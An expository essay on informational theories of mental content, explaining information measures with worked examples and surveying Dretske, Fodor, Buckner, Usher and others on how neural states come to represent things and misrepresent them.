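# Informational theories of mental content and the information available to a system

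## The question and the measures of information it needs

Informational theories of mental content are attempts to explain how a state inside a brain or another physical system can be about something outside that system. They share the idea that a state is about whatever it carries information about, roughly as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske built such a theory on the mathematics of communication in 1981. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* (Artiga and Sebastián, 2020) examines newer versions, which are designed with cognitive science in mind and use statistics that neuroscientists also use. Since almost any state carries information about many things, each theory needs a way to pick out the information that determines what the state is about.

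Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of the macaque, a large region of the brain that serves object recognition, fire strongly when the monkey sees a face. Neurophysiologists have known of such neurons for more than forty years. By the criterion in *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*, a face-selective neuron responds at least twice as much to faces as to similar shapes and objects, across changes in the size and position of the image on the retina. Most neuroscientists would readily say that the firing of such a neuron stands for a face. But the firing also correlates with the pattern of light reaching the eye and with the responses of cells in the retina and earlier areas of the visual cortex. If the laboratory happens to show its faces in the morning, the firing correlates with the time of day as well. Anyone who knew the statistics could use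 the firing to make a fair guess at any of these. What makes the firing stand for a face rather than for one of the other things it correlates with?

Recordings alone do not settle the question. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, 2020) reports recordings from face-selective areas in two macaques. The animals held their gaze still while large natural scenes appeared at many positions, so that each part of a scene fell in turn on the small part of the visual field the neurons respond to. The neurons responded to faces, as expected. In one area, the middle lateral face patch, they also responded to heads hidden behind masks, baskets and paper bags. When the experimenters put the same non-face object into a picture twice, once above a body and once elsewhere, the neurons responded more to the copy above the body. Responses to hidden faces came about 30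 to 40 milliseconds later than responses to visible ones.

The paper's title describes the neurons as making a mistake, and perhaps they did, but whether the same spikes count as a mistake depends on what they are about. There is usually a face behind a paper bag, so firing at the bag is arguably correct. An object above a body has no face behind it, so firing there is an error if the firing is about faces, but not if it is about places where a face should be. One could even insist that the monkeys saw only pictures, in which case any firing about real faces was an error on every trial.

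### Representation, content and error

A representation is an inner state or structure that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its content is what it is about. A representation misrepresents when it occurs although what it represents is absent or different. Correctness therefore depends on both the state of the world and the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on the weather, but also on its being about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot could be false on a sunny day. Similarly, we can't call the response to a hat an error until we have settled what the response is about.

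Content differs from a simpler kind of meaning in that it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a girl named Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles. If she doesn't have measles, the spots never meant that she did. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well, and is then false. Philosophers call the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. Thoughts, like the sentence, can be false without losing their meaning. An informational theory starts from a relation much like the one between spots and measles, so it has to explain how a relation that allows for error can arise from it.

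A theory of content must also avoid presupposing meaning. Paul Grice's account of what a speaker means by an utterance does presuppose it, because it appeals to the speaker's intention to affect an audience that recognises that very intention, and intentions are themselves about things. His account may still be right about language. Informational theories aim to explain content in terms that don't mention content, such as causes, probabilities and perhaps a history of natural selection. Information looks promising because one event can raise the probability of another whether or not anybody interprets either of them.

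The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives three further requirements for a theory of content. First, the theory must allow that A can represent B without B representing A. Second, it must allow a representation to have a distant object as its content. Many neuroscientists want to say that activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, represents the colour of a cab in the street. A theory on which it represented activity in V1, an earlier visual area, would pick out the wrong stage in the causal chain from the cab to V4. Third, the theory should identify what the activity represents for the system in which it occurs, not merely what a scientist can conclude from it.

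### Entropy and the information measures

The mathematics begins with uncertainty. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a coin (heads or tails) or a neuron in a given tenth of a second (firing or silent). Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable's value:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

The sum runs over all the values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) interprets entropy in bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

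Learning one variable often reduces the uncertainty about another. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that on average remains about X once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

In the second form, the sum runs over all pairs of values and compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when they are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either variable. It is also symmetric, so the neuron provides as much information about the face as the face provides about the neuron. Since representation runs only one way, a theory based on mutual information needs something else to determine the direction.

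Pointwise mutual information makes the same comparison for a single pair of values, say a response R and a state of the world S:

pointwise mutual information = log₂ [ P(R|S) / P(R) ]

The pointwise value is positive when S makes R more likely than it would otherwise be, negative when S makes R less likely, and zero when S makes no difference. Mutual information is the average of these values over all pairs, each weighted by how often it occurs. This average is never negative, even though single values can be. Philosophers often use "information" in a weaker, non-quantitative sense, called correlational information here. One state carries correlational information about another whenever it changes the other's probability, which means that the pointwise value differs from zero.

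The remaining measure brings in a third variable. Conditional mutual information is the information that X and Y share once Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Taking a third variable into account can remove the information that two variables share, or create it. Timme and Lapish give the example of three magic coins that always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit, but they share nothing given the third, because the third shows how both landed. The laboratory that shows its faces in the morning could be a similar case. The neuron and the clock share information, but if they do so only because of the schedule of faces, that information disappears once one knows whether a face was on the screen. To see how a third variable can create a dependence, suppose that two coins are fair and independent, and that a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does. The first two share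 no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits given the third.

### A detector that errs one time in ten

Suppose a face is present half of the time, and a detector fires when there is a face and stays silent when there is none, but gets it wrong 10% of the time in either case. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it with the example of a noisy disk drive that sometimes flips a bit.

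Before anyone looks at the detector, the uncertainty about the face is 1 bit. Afterwards, whether the detector has fired or not, one possibility has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The uncertainty that remains is

0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ (1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A detector that is right nine times in ten thus removes only a little more than half of the uncertainty. The pairs of coins in Timme and Lapish's tutorial that agree four times in five correspond to a detector with an error rate of 20%, and the same sum gives them about 0.28 bits.

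The pointwise values come out as follows.

| World | Detector | Probability of the pair | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | fires | 0.45 | log₂ (0.9/0.5) = 0.848 |
| face | silent | 0.05 | log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −2.322 |
| no face | fires | 0.05 | log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −2.322 |
| no face | silent | 0.45 | log₂ (0.9/0.5) = 0.848 |

The average of the four pointwise values, weighted by their probabilities, is by definition the mutual information, 0.531. Mutual information relates two variables, here whether a face is present and whether the detector fires, while pointwise mutual information relates particular values of those variables, such as firing and a face. Several later arguments depend on this difference, and two changes to the example show it clearly.

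If the detector is reversed so that it is wrong 90% of the time, it fires mostly when there is no face, and the pointwise values in the table change places. The mutual information is still 0.531 bits. Timme and Lapish likewise warn that the amount of information two neurons share does not show whether one excites or inhibits the other. A theory that relies on mutual information alone can at best identify which variable a detector is about. It needs a further step to establish that firing means "face" rather than "no face".

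If the original detector is used where faces are present only one time in ten, it is just as reliable as before, but the mutual information drops to 0.211 bits, mainly because there is less uncertainty to remove. The pointwise value for firing and a face rises from 0.848 to 2.322, because a face now makes firing five times as likely as it is overall. Both measures depend on how often things happen in some range of situations, and in an experiment the experimenter chooses that range. If the experimenter showed only faces, the mutual information between the neuron's firing and the presence of a face would be zero.

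The answer in bits can also depend on the choice of variables, such as whether a researcher counts the spikes in a time window or records their exact pattern, and how many bins a continuous quantity is sorted into. In face-selective neurons, the time of measurement matters too. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how these neurons' preferences for image features changed over time as monkeys viewed 1,525 pictures of faces and 1,392 of other objects. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the responses to faces depended on the same features as the responses to other objects, in a way suited to detecting a face. At around 100 milliseconds, the population switched in less than 20 milliseconds to a code that helps to tell one face from another. In the middle lateral patch, 62% of the cells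 clearly reversed their preference along the two main dimensions of the feature space. An early spike count and a late one from the same neuron are therefore different variables, and they may carry information about different things.

### Two notions of function

Statistics of this kind do not make one response correct and another a mistake. Many theories of content base that distinction on biological function, which can be defined in two ways. A part's etiological function is the activity that explains why the part was selected or retained. The thumping noises a heart makes can be useful to a doctor, but the heart's etiological function is to pump blood, because hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped. Garson (2017), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, widens the notion to include activities that contributed to the bearer's being retained within a population,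 even if they did not help it to reproduce. A part's causal-role function is what it now contributes to a capacity of the whole system, whatever its past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of the kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood. On the causal-role definition, a perfect duplicate made yesterday would have the same function. The etiological notion makes malfunction easy to understand, because a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. It is less obvious how a part can fail in a causal role that it no longer plays. This advantage helps to explain why theories that ground content in function had all taken the etiological notion for granted, as Nanay (2014) reports in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, where he proposes to replace that notion.

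### Carried, available and used information

Mutual information measures what someone who knew all the probabilities could work out from a state, but the system that contains the state may be able to work out much less. Carried information is all the information that an ideal outside observer could get from a state. Available information is the part of it that the system's own mechanisms can extract. Used information is the part of the available information that actually affects later processing or behaviour. The readout is the process inside the system that takes a state as input and acts on it.

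Suppose that a neuron in a monkey's brain fires 0, 1, 10 or 11 times in a tenth of a second. A face adds ten spikes and a lit lamp adds one, and the face and the light occur independently, each with probability one half. An observer who counts every spike can recover both facts, so the neuron carries 2 bits about them. But if the only readout is a second cell that responds to five or more spikes, that cell responds to faces whether or not the lamp is lit, and only the bit about the face is available to the monkey. The monkey uses that bit if the second cell's response makes it turn its eyes. If the response has no further effect, the bit is available but unused.

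Tree rings are the limiting case, because they carry information about the tree's age and none of it is available to the tree. A forester can learn the age by counting the rings, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that nothing in the tree reads them.

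## Dretske's account and the problem of error

Dretske wanted to build a theory of content on information that, like the information in tree rings, exists whether or not anyone extracts it. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske (1983) takes from communication theory the idea that a signal carries information about a source when it depends lawfully on that source. He had less use for the theory's averages, because he was interested in the content of a single signal, for example that somebody's grandmother has had a stroke. We can average the amounts of information in news of a stroke and news of a wedding, but not their contents.

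His definition, for a signal R and a state of affairs S, is this:

R carries the information that S if and only if P(S | R, k) = 1 and P(S | k) < 1

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. If a chess player knows that a knight is on one of two squares, a signal that it isn't on the first carries the information that it is on the second. For someone who doesn't know this, the same signal carries only the information that the knight isn't on the first square. The definition also assumes that some circumstances stay stable, such as the stiffness of the spring in a voltmeter. Dretske calls these channel conditions. A petrol gauge therefore carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, under these conditions, its reading makes this certain. The face detector that is right nine times in ten does not carry the information that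 a face is present, although its output shares 0.531 bits of mutual information with the presence of faces.

### Why certainty

Dretske argues that a signal carries the information that S only if it gives S a probability of 1, although a probability of 0.9 would be much easier to find in nature. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could give S and T a probability of 0.91 each, but give the two together only 0.83 if they were independent. It would then carry the information that S and the information that T, but not the information that S and T. A threshold of 0.9 would also conflict with his xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. When each link has a probability of 0.91, the probability of A given C can be below 0.9, so C could fail to carry the information that A even though both links meet the threshold.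 Dretske also wants to define knowledge as belief caused by information. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no point short of certainty at which a high probability would be enough for knowledge.

The certainty must also have a lawful basis. A thermometer carries information about its own room but not about the one next door, even if both happen to be equally warm, because its reading would have been different if its own room had been colder.

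Information in this sense isn't yet content, because a single signal carries so much of it. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Dretske's answer was that a system forms a belief by discarding most of this information. When someone sees a red apple in a bowl, the visual experience carries information about the apple's colour, size and surroundings, but the belief that it is an apple keeps only one piece. Which piece it keeps depends on the properties of the incoming signals that cause the belief. Every sample from which a child learns the concept of water contains oxygen, and so also carries the information that oxygen is present. But a child who has learned the concept doesn't apply it to rust, which also contains oxygen, so the child has become sensitive to the information about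 water rather than oxygen.

### Two troubles

If R ever occurs without S, in circumstances that have some probability and that the channel conditions don't exclude, then P(S | R) is below 1 and R does not carry the information that S. Such circumstances nearly always exist. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes gives the example of a Geiger counter. No counter in a complicated experiment is perfectly efficient, and physicists expect some false alarms and misses, but it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem and illustrates it with a doorbell. Dretske can count the soundness of the wires among the channel conditions, but children ring and run away often enough that a ringing bell is not certain evidence of a visitor.

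The other problem is that a state that meets the definition cannot misrepresent. If the content of R is the information it carries, then P(S | R) = 1, and the probability that S is false when R occurs is zero. Dretske is happy to accept this about information. He compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But he wanted to explain beliefs, which can be false.

Stricter channel conditions help with the first trouble but not the second. Suppose that in good light only dogs trigger a particular brain state, so the state is then a sure sign of a dog. The mistakes happen in bad light, where foxes trigger it too. We still need a reason to say that the state means "dog" there rather than "dog or fox". The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The right conditions are also hard to choose. Ryder (2009), in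 *Problems of representation II*, points out that recognising a tuba may require good light while recognising a star requires the opposite, so we seem to need to know what a state is about before we can say which conditions suit it.

### The disjunction problem

Fodor gave the best-known version of the problem in 1984. His argument starts with a brain state, X, that we would like to interpret as meaning "dog".

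1. X means whatever its occurrence carries information about, in Dretske's sense.
2. Dogs trigger X, and so do foxes when they are far away or the light is poor.
3. So X does not make it certain that a dog is present, and X does not mean "dog".
4. If nothing else triggers X, it does make it certain that a dog or a fox is present.
5. So X means "dog or fox".
6. A fox is a dog or a fox, so X is correct when a fox triggers it.

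Anything else that triggers X, such as a blow to the head, also becomes part of its content, just as foxes do, so no occurrence of X is ever an error. The same problem arises with instruments. In Ryder's example, alcohol can leak from a thermometer through a small hole, so the height of the column guarantees only that either the temperature is 10°C and there is no hole, or it is 10.5°C and there is a hole of a certain size, and so on for every possible fault.

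Anyone who holds that X means "dog" has to replace the first premise with one that counts only some of the things that trigger X. The replacement must exclude foxes for a reason that doesn't depend on what X means.

### Repairs that look to the past

Dretske's own proposal was that only what happens while a system is learning determines what its internal states mean. His first example is a map, where a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. The ink still means water when a careless map-maker puts it in the wrong spot. Nobody assigns a brain state the function of carrying information, but Dretske thought that teaching could have the same effect. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and gives some kind of feedback, until a structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that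 something is a bird. When the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure responds and misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

For this to work, the structure must correlate perfectly with birds during training. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that learners make mistakes throughout training and that experts go on improving for decades, so no clear date separates learning from use. But the disjunction returns even if there is such a date and training goes perfectly. Suppose only dogs trigger X during training, and a fox triggers it the morning after training ends. Had the fox walked past a day earlier, it would have triggered X then too, so X was already sensitive to dogs or foxes during training.

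Dretske can't just reply that no fox walked past during the training, because his own account requires more than an accidental correlation. If every sphere in some region happened to be plastic, a state could carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. The absence of foxes is an accident of the same sort. He could treat their absence as a channel condition, but then he would need a reason to exclude foxes rather than, say, poodles. The obvious reason is that the teacher meant to teach "dog". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor objected that the theory would then rely on the teacher's intention, which already has content.

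Errors may also occur without any earlier period of success. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is coloured. Our colour experiences would then always be wrong in the same way, and she argues that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have difficulty allowing for this.

In his later work Dretske relied more on function. As Buckner reconstructs it, reinforcement learning gives an inner state control over some behaviour because the state indicates, more or less reliably, a condition in which the behaviour is rewarded. The state then has the function of indicating that condition. This function is etiological, and natural selection can also produce such functions. Ryder imagines a type of neuron that spreads through a population because it responds to edges and so improves the animals' vision.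 If a bright flash sets off one of these neurons, the neuron represents an edge where there is none. The correlation between a state and what it represents no longer has to be perfect, because the state's function determines what counts as correct.

The function is hard to specify exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of rabbits with an inner state that makes them freeze when a dog is near. Rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog survive just as well, so perhaps selection favoured a state that detects dog-lookalikes. Defenders of the theory reply that the state was useful because only real dogs eat rabbits. But if the function depends on why the state was useful, "predator" seems at least as good an answer as "dog". Buckner finds the same problem in learning. A state that controls how a bird snaps at its food may correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small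 dark moving specks, all of which also correlate with the reward. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the state means "prey", but not if it means "small dark moving speck".

Appealing to function answers part of the original objection, since a state can now represent something that is absent when the state occurs. A narrower version of the disjunction problem remains for candidate contents that occurred together in the history that produced the function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

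Theories of this kind also make content depend on the right past. Ryder discusses Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man that lightning happens to create in a swamp. Swampman would behave exactly as the man does, but on the usual versions of the theory his thoughts would be about nothing, since he has no history of selection or learning.

### Dependence between causes

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence requires no history. It ranks the causes of X. Foxes trigger X only because people mistake them for dogs, whereas dogs don't trigger X because of anything about foxes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, X means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause X, if anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round, and if this dependence holds at the present moment rather than as a result of past events. Applied to the fox, the theory requires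 two counterfactuals:

- If dogs did not cause X, foxes would not cause X either.
- If foxes did not cause X, dogs still would.

The counterfactual about foxes is plausible, since dogs would still trigger X if a person's eyesight improved so much that foxes no longer fooled her. The theory also excludes "dog or fox" as the content, because the power of dogs or foxes to trigger X depends on the power of dogs to trigger it, but not the reverse. The requirement about the present moment handles cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but salivation is not a thought about food.

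The counterfactual about dogs is harder to defend. If dogs stopped triggering X because they came to look quite different, foxes in poor light would still look as they do now and would presumably still trigger X. For foxes to stop triggering X when dogs do, we have to imagine a person who has stopped using X for dogs, and so has no reason to apply it to things she mistakes for dogs. That is natural enough, but it explains the dependence by what X means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several critics make this objection. X is presumably some neurochemical event that many natural causes could produce, and it is hard to see, without appealing to meaning, why foxes could cause it only because dogs can.

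An electrode is a simpler example, since it could trigger X without dogs playing any part. As Ryder explains, Fodor can reply that his conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, so states that electrodes can trigger merely fall outside the theory. But perhaps electrodes could trigger any brain state, in which case the theory would apply to none of them.

### Correction in the future

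On Buckner's forward-looking theory, the content of a state is the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if the system's error-correcting learning revised it in its present environment. He illustrates this with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a neural network that receives highly processed sensory signals and predicts the next ones. It compares each prediction with the signals that arrive and changes its connections to reduce similar errors. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input layer, so it can't memorise every regularity and has to treat inputs alike when they lead to the same outcomes. Over time it tends to settle on clusters of features that occur together, such as those of a kind of animal.

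Suppose such a system takes a plastic decoy for a duck. Its past experience leads it to predict quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it gives more weight to quacking the next time. Revisions that improve its predictions tend to last, and they bring the state closer to responding only to ducks. So the state already means "duck" when the decoy triggers it. Similarly, X means "dog" and not "dog or fox" if the surprises that foxes cause would lead the system that has X to tell dogs from foxes.

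Buckner's theory can explain error even when past use does little to show what a concept is about. At the age of three, Buckner's daughter saw her first tiger and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so no earlier period of success could show that her concept was about cats only. But she would soon learn the difference, and on Buckner's theory that is why calling the tiger a kitty was a mistake. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets, however often it gets no food from them, has no content of this kind.

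The account would be circular if the system detected its errors by checking whether a duck was present. Buckner replies that the system checks only for the quacking and feathers it predicted. The states that register quacking and feathers must then already have content, which he explains by appeal to simpler kinds of content that come from natural selection and basic learning. This leaves open whether a state at that simpler level means "fly" or "dark speck". His definition also refers to learning that functions properly, so it still needs an account of function.

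Buckner also accepts consequences that others may find uncomfortable. In a different environment, the child's state might have been more likely to end up tracking tigers, or to split in two, and its content would then have been different. Content cannot go beyond what the system could eventually learn to distinguish. If nothing is coloured but our colour experiences never lead to a failed prediction, the theory gives us no obvious way to call them mistaken.

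The theory does suggest experiments. In one that Buckner took part in, ravens learned to watch through a peephole while an experimenter hid food, which they could then steal. Later they hid their own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded it as they did when they could see another raven, although no other bird was there and they had no gaze to observe. Buckner argues that the ravens had extended the concept of seeing to a new cue. He takes this as evidence that they represent seeing and not just the direction of a gaze, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

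### Information without certainty

Another option is to drop the demand for certainty at the start. Suppes saw nothing wrong with the results that Dretske wanted to avoid. It is an ordinary fact about probability that two probable things may be less probable together, and people expect copies of copies to deteriorate. Suppose that a second device copies the face detector's output and also errs one time in ten. Its output is correct 82% of the time, and the mutual information falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits, so a good deal of the information remains.

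The weakest replacement for Dretske's definition is correlational information, which requires only that P(S | R) ≠ P(S). Nicholas Shea's theory of content starts from this relation. Scarantino defends a very similar notion, defined relative to background data, and distinguishes positive information, which raises the probability of S, from negative information, which lowers it. He also points out that Dretske's definition combines whether a signal raises a probability with how high that probability ends up. A signal that raises the probability of a fire from 0.001 to 0.1 carries positive information about a fire, although there is probably no fire.

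Brian Skyrms, who studies how signals acquire meaning, bases an account of content on this relation. As *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains, a signal carries information about some part of the world when it changes the probabilities of the states that part can be in. Its content is the whole pattern of these changes. Skyrms measures each change by the pointwise mutual information between the signal and the state.

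Suppose that an eagle is near a group of monkeys 20% of the time, and that a sentry calls 90% of the time when an eagle is near and 10% of the time when none is. The probability of a call is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability of an eagle given a call is 0.18 / 0.26 = 9/13.

| State | Probability before the call | Probability after the call | log₂ (after / before) |
|---|---|---|---|
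| eagle | 0.2 | 9/13 = 0.692 | 1.79 |
| no eagle | 0.8 | 4/13 = 0.308 | −1.38 |

The content of the call is the pair of numbers in the last column. Skyrms measures how much information the call carries by averaging these numbers, weighting each by the probability after the call, which gives about 0.82 bits. Silence carries only 0.20 bits, because an eagle was already unlikely. The average over calls and silences is the mutual information, 0.36 bits. Isaac (2018) also holds that a list of such logarithms completely represents a signal's information content.

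The monkeys can now call when there is no eagle, but it isn't clear that such a call is false. The call shifts the probabilities by the same amounts whether or not an eagle is there, and a pair of shifts is neither true nor false. Skyrms's account does allow content that can be true or false when a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero, because the signal then rules those states out. But a state with zero probability given the signal does not occur together with it, so error is again impossible. *Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which different states receive different signals. If the monkeys call only for eagles in the nearest such arrangement, the call means "eagle" and a call without an eagle is false. Correctness then depends on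 how the signals would work in that arrangement rather than on the current probabilities.

Correlational information is also extremely common. Suppose that the sun is shining on 80% of the occasions when an eagle is near and on 50% of the others, and that the sentry responds only to eagles. The call then raises the probability of sunshine from 0.56 to 0.71. For any condition Y that affects the call at most through its connection with eagles,

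P(Y | call) − P(Y) = [P(eagle | call) − P(eagle)] × [P(Y | eagle) − P(Y | no eagle)]

The first factor is 0.49, so the product is zero only if Y is exactly as probable with an eagle as without one. The call therefore carries correlational information about everything else that eagles make more or less likely, such as the time of day, the season and the number of rabbits in the open. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about light-sensitive cells in the eye. Their activity raises the probability that photons are striking the retina, but also that the day is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. If raising a probability were enough for content, the cells would represent all of these. In some theories, a state therefore represents only what it depends on most strongly, while Shea requires that the system exploit the correlation.

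## Content as the strongest statistical dependence

The sentry's call makes an eagle about 3.5 times as probable as before, and sunshine only about 1.3 times. If the call is about whatever it depends on most, it is about eagles. The psychologist Usher (2001) makes this idea exact in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*. He argues that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information between particular values, rather than the objects that caused it on a given occasion.

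Artiga and Sebastián write the theory as two conditions. A state Rᵢ represents a thing Sᵢ if and only if, for every rival thing Sⱼ and every rival state Rⱼ,

1. P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ)
2. P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

The first condition requires Sᵢ to make Rᵢ more probable than any other external thing does. The second requires Rᵢ to make Sᵢ more probable than any other state does. Whether each condition is met depends on which alternatives are included in the comparison. A theory's candidate set is the set of external things that it allows as possible contents of a state.

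Both conditions follow from pointwise mutual information, which we can write in two ways:

log₂ [ P(R|S) / P(R) ] = log₂ [ P(S|R) / P(S) ]

For a given state, P(R) on the left-hand side is the same for every thing, and the logarithm always rises with the number inside it. The thing with the highest value is therefore the one with the highest P(R|S), which is the first condition. For a given thing, P(S) on the right-hand side is the same for every state, so the state with the highest value is the one with the highest P(S|R), which is the second condition. In a table with a row for each state, a column for each thing and the pointwise value in each cell, a state represents a thing when their cell has the highest value in both its row and its column.

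### Dogs, mammals and false alarms

Artiga and Sebastián's example has two populations of neurons. DOG responds mainly to dogs but sometimes to similar animals, while MAMMAL responds to all kinds of mammals. The numbers below are invented but fit this description.

| | dog | fox | cow | none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of meeting it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability that it triggers DOG | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
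| Probability that it triggers MAMMAL | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

Dogs trigger DOG more reliably than anything else does, so DOG and dogs meet the first condition. MAMMAL and dogs also meet it, and dogs trigger MAMMAL even more reliably than they trigger DOG. Of the two populations, only DOG meets the second condition and therefore represents dogs. When DOG is active, the probability of a dog is 0.16/0.18 = 0.89. When MAMMAL is active, it is 0.18/0.41 = 0.44, because MAMMAL is so often active for other reasons.

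A fox triggers DOG one time in five, and each time DOG misrepresents the fox. Fodor's argument that such a state must mean "dog or fox" fails here because the probability that DOG is active given a dog or a fox is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 given a dog. In general, the probability of a state given "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, is a weighted average of its probabilities given A and given B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The theory gets this result without a training period or a list of good viewing conditions.

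The same averaging also rules out mammals, the obvious candidate, as the content of MAMMAL. The probability that MAMMAL is active is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 given a mammal of any of the three kinds, but 0.9 given a dog, so "mammal" fails the first condition. "Dog" fails the second, so MAMMAL has no content. To avoid this, a defender would have to keep dogs and mammals out of the same candidate set, or assume that every kind of mammal triggers the population equally often.

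The theory also allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, considers a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose a predator is near on 5% of occasions, and the animal's alarm state occurs on 95% of these and on 20% of the rest. The alarm then occurs on 23.75% of all occasions, and a predator is near on only a fifth of those. If the alarm represented whatever is usually present when it occurs, it would represent the absence of danger. But Usher compares objects by the probability of the state given each object, and uses the probability of the object given each state only when comparing states. A predator makes the alarm much more probable than safety does (0.95 against 0.2), so the alarm represents a predator. "Most likely to have caused it" therefore can't mean the most frequent cause.

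On this view, errors don't require a malfunction, since a noisy brain that sorts things by probability will make some even when it works normally. Content doesn't require a history either. Usher describes an experiment in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then changed the task. Some prefrontal neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. He argues that they now represent long-legged animals, whereas a theory based on etiological function probably implies that they still represent cats. He also accepts that Swampman's thoughts have the same content as ours if Swampman can identify things as well as we can. Besides the strongest dependence, the theory requires that the thing represented be a cause of the state.

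### Other ways to define the strongest dependence

Robert Rupert's 1999 theory, as Artiga and Sebastián present it, uses only forward probabilities (the probability of the state given the thing). A state represents the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Natural kinds are usually species, chemical elements and the like, but Rupert counts any kind that is useful to a successful science, as long as that science doesn't appeal to mental content. His theory allows error, because foxes can trigger DOG without being the kind most efficient at causing it. Without the second condition, however, two states can represent the same kind. With the numbers above, MAMMAL would represent dogs.

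The greatest surprise reduction model, a more recent proposal, defines the content of a signal s as the event e with which it has the highest pointwise mutual information, provided the value is positive. This value measures how much the signal changes the event's probability. The sentry's call has a value of 1.79 for an eagle and 0.34 for sunshine, so of these two it means "eagle", and a call made when no eagle is present is false. Skyrms treated the whole list of values as the content, so a call could not be wrong. The newer model allows for error because it selects only the event with the highest value.

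A signal can raise the probability of one event by the largest factor and still leave another event more probable. Suppose a farmyard signal raises the probability of a duck from 0.4 to 0.5 and the probability of a chicken from 0.1 to 0.4. On this account the signal means "chicken", although a duck is still more likely. The account ranks events in almost the same way as Usher's first condition. Since P(e|s)/P(e) equals P(s|e)/P(s), the event whose probability rises by the largest factor is also the event that makes the signal most probable. The two rankings can differ only because the model takes P(e) to be the event's average probability across the signals in the system, which may not be its overall probability.

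In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) derives a theory from computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists often show an animal many stimuli and look for the one that makes a cell respond most strongly. This observer's perspective concerns P(R|S). The animal has only the response and must work out from it what is there, so its perspective concerns P(S|R). Artiga and Sebastián report that Eliasmith thinks neuroscientists rely too much on the observer's perspective and forget the animal's.

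Eliasmith's theory uses a single measure, the mutual information between neural responses and their possible causes. In this theory, a state refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions, such as different distances and light levels. Eliasmith calls this set the referent and uses "content" for the properties that the state ascribes to it. For example, a population of neurons might ascribe to an object a position ten degrees from the midline. Eliasmith's referent corresponds to what Usher calls content.

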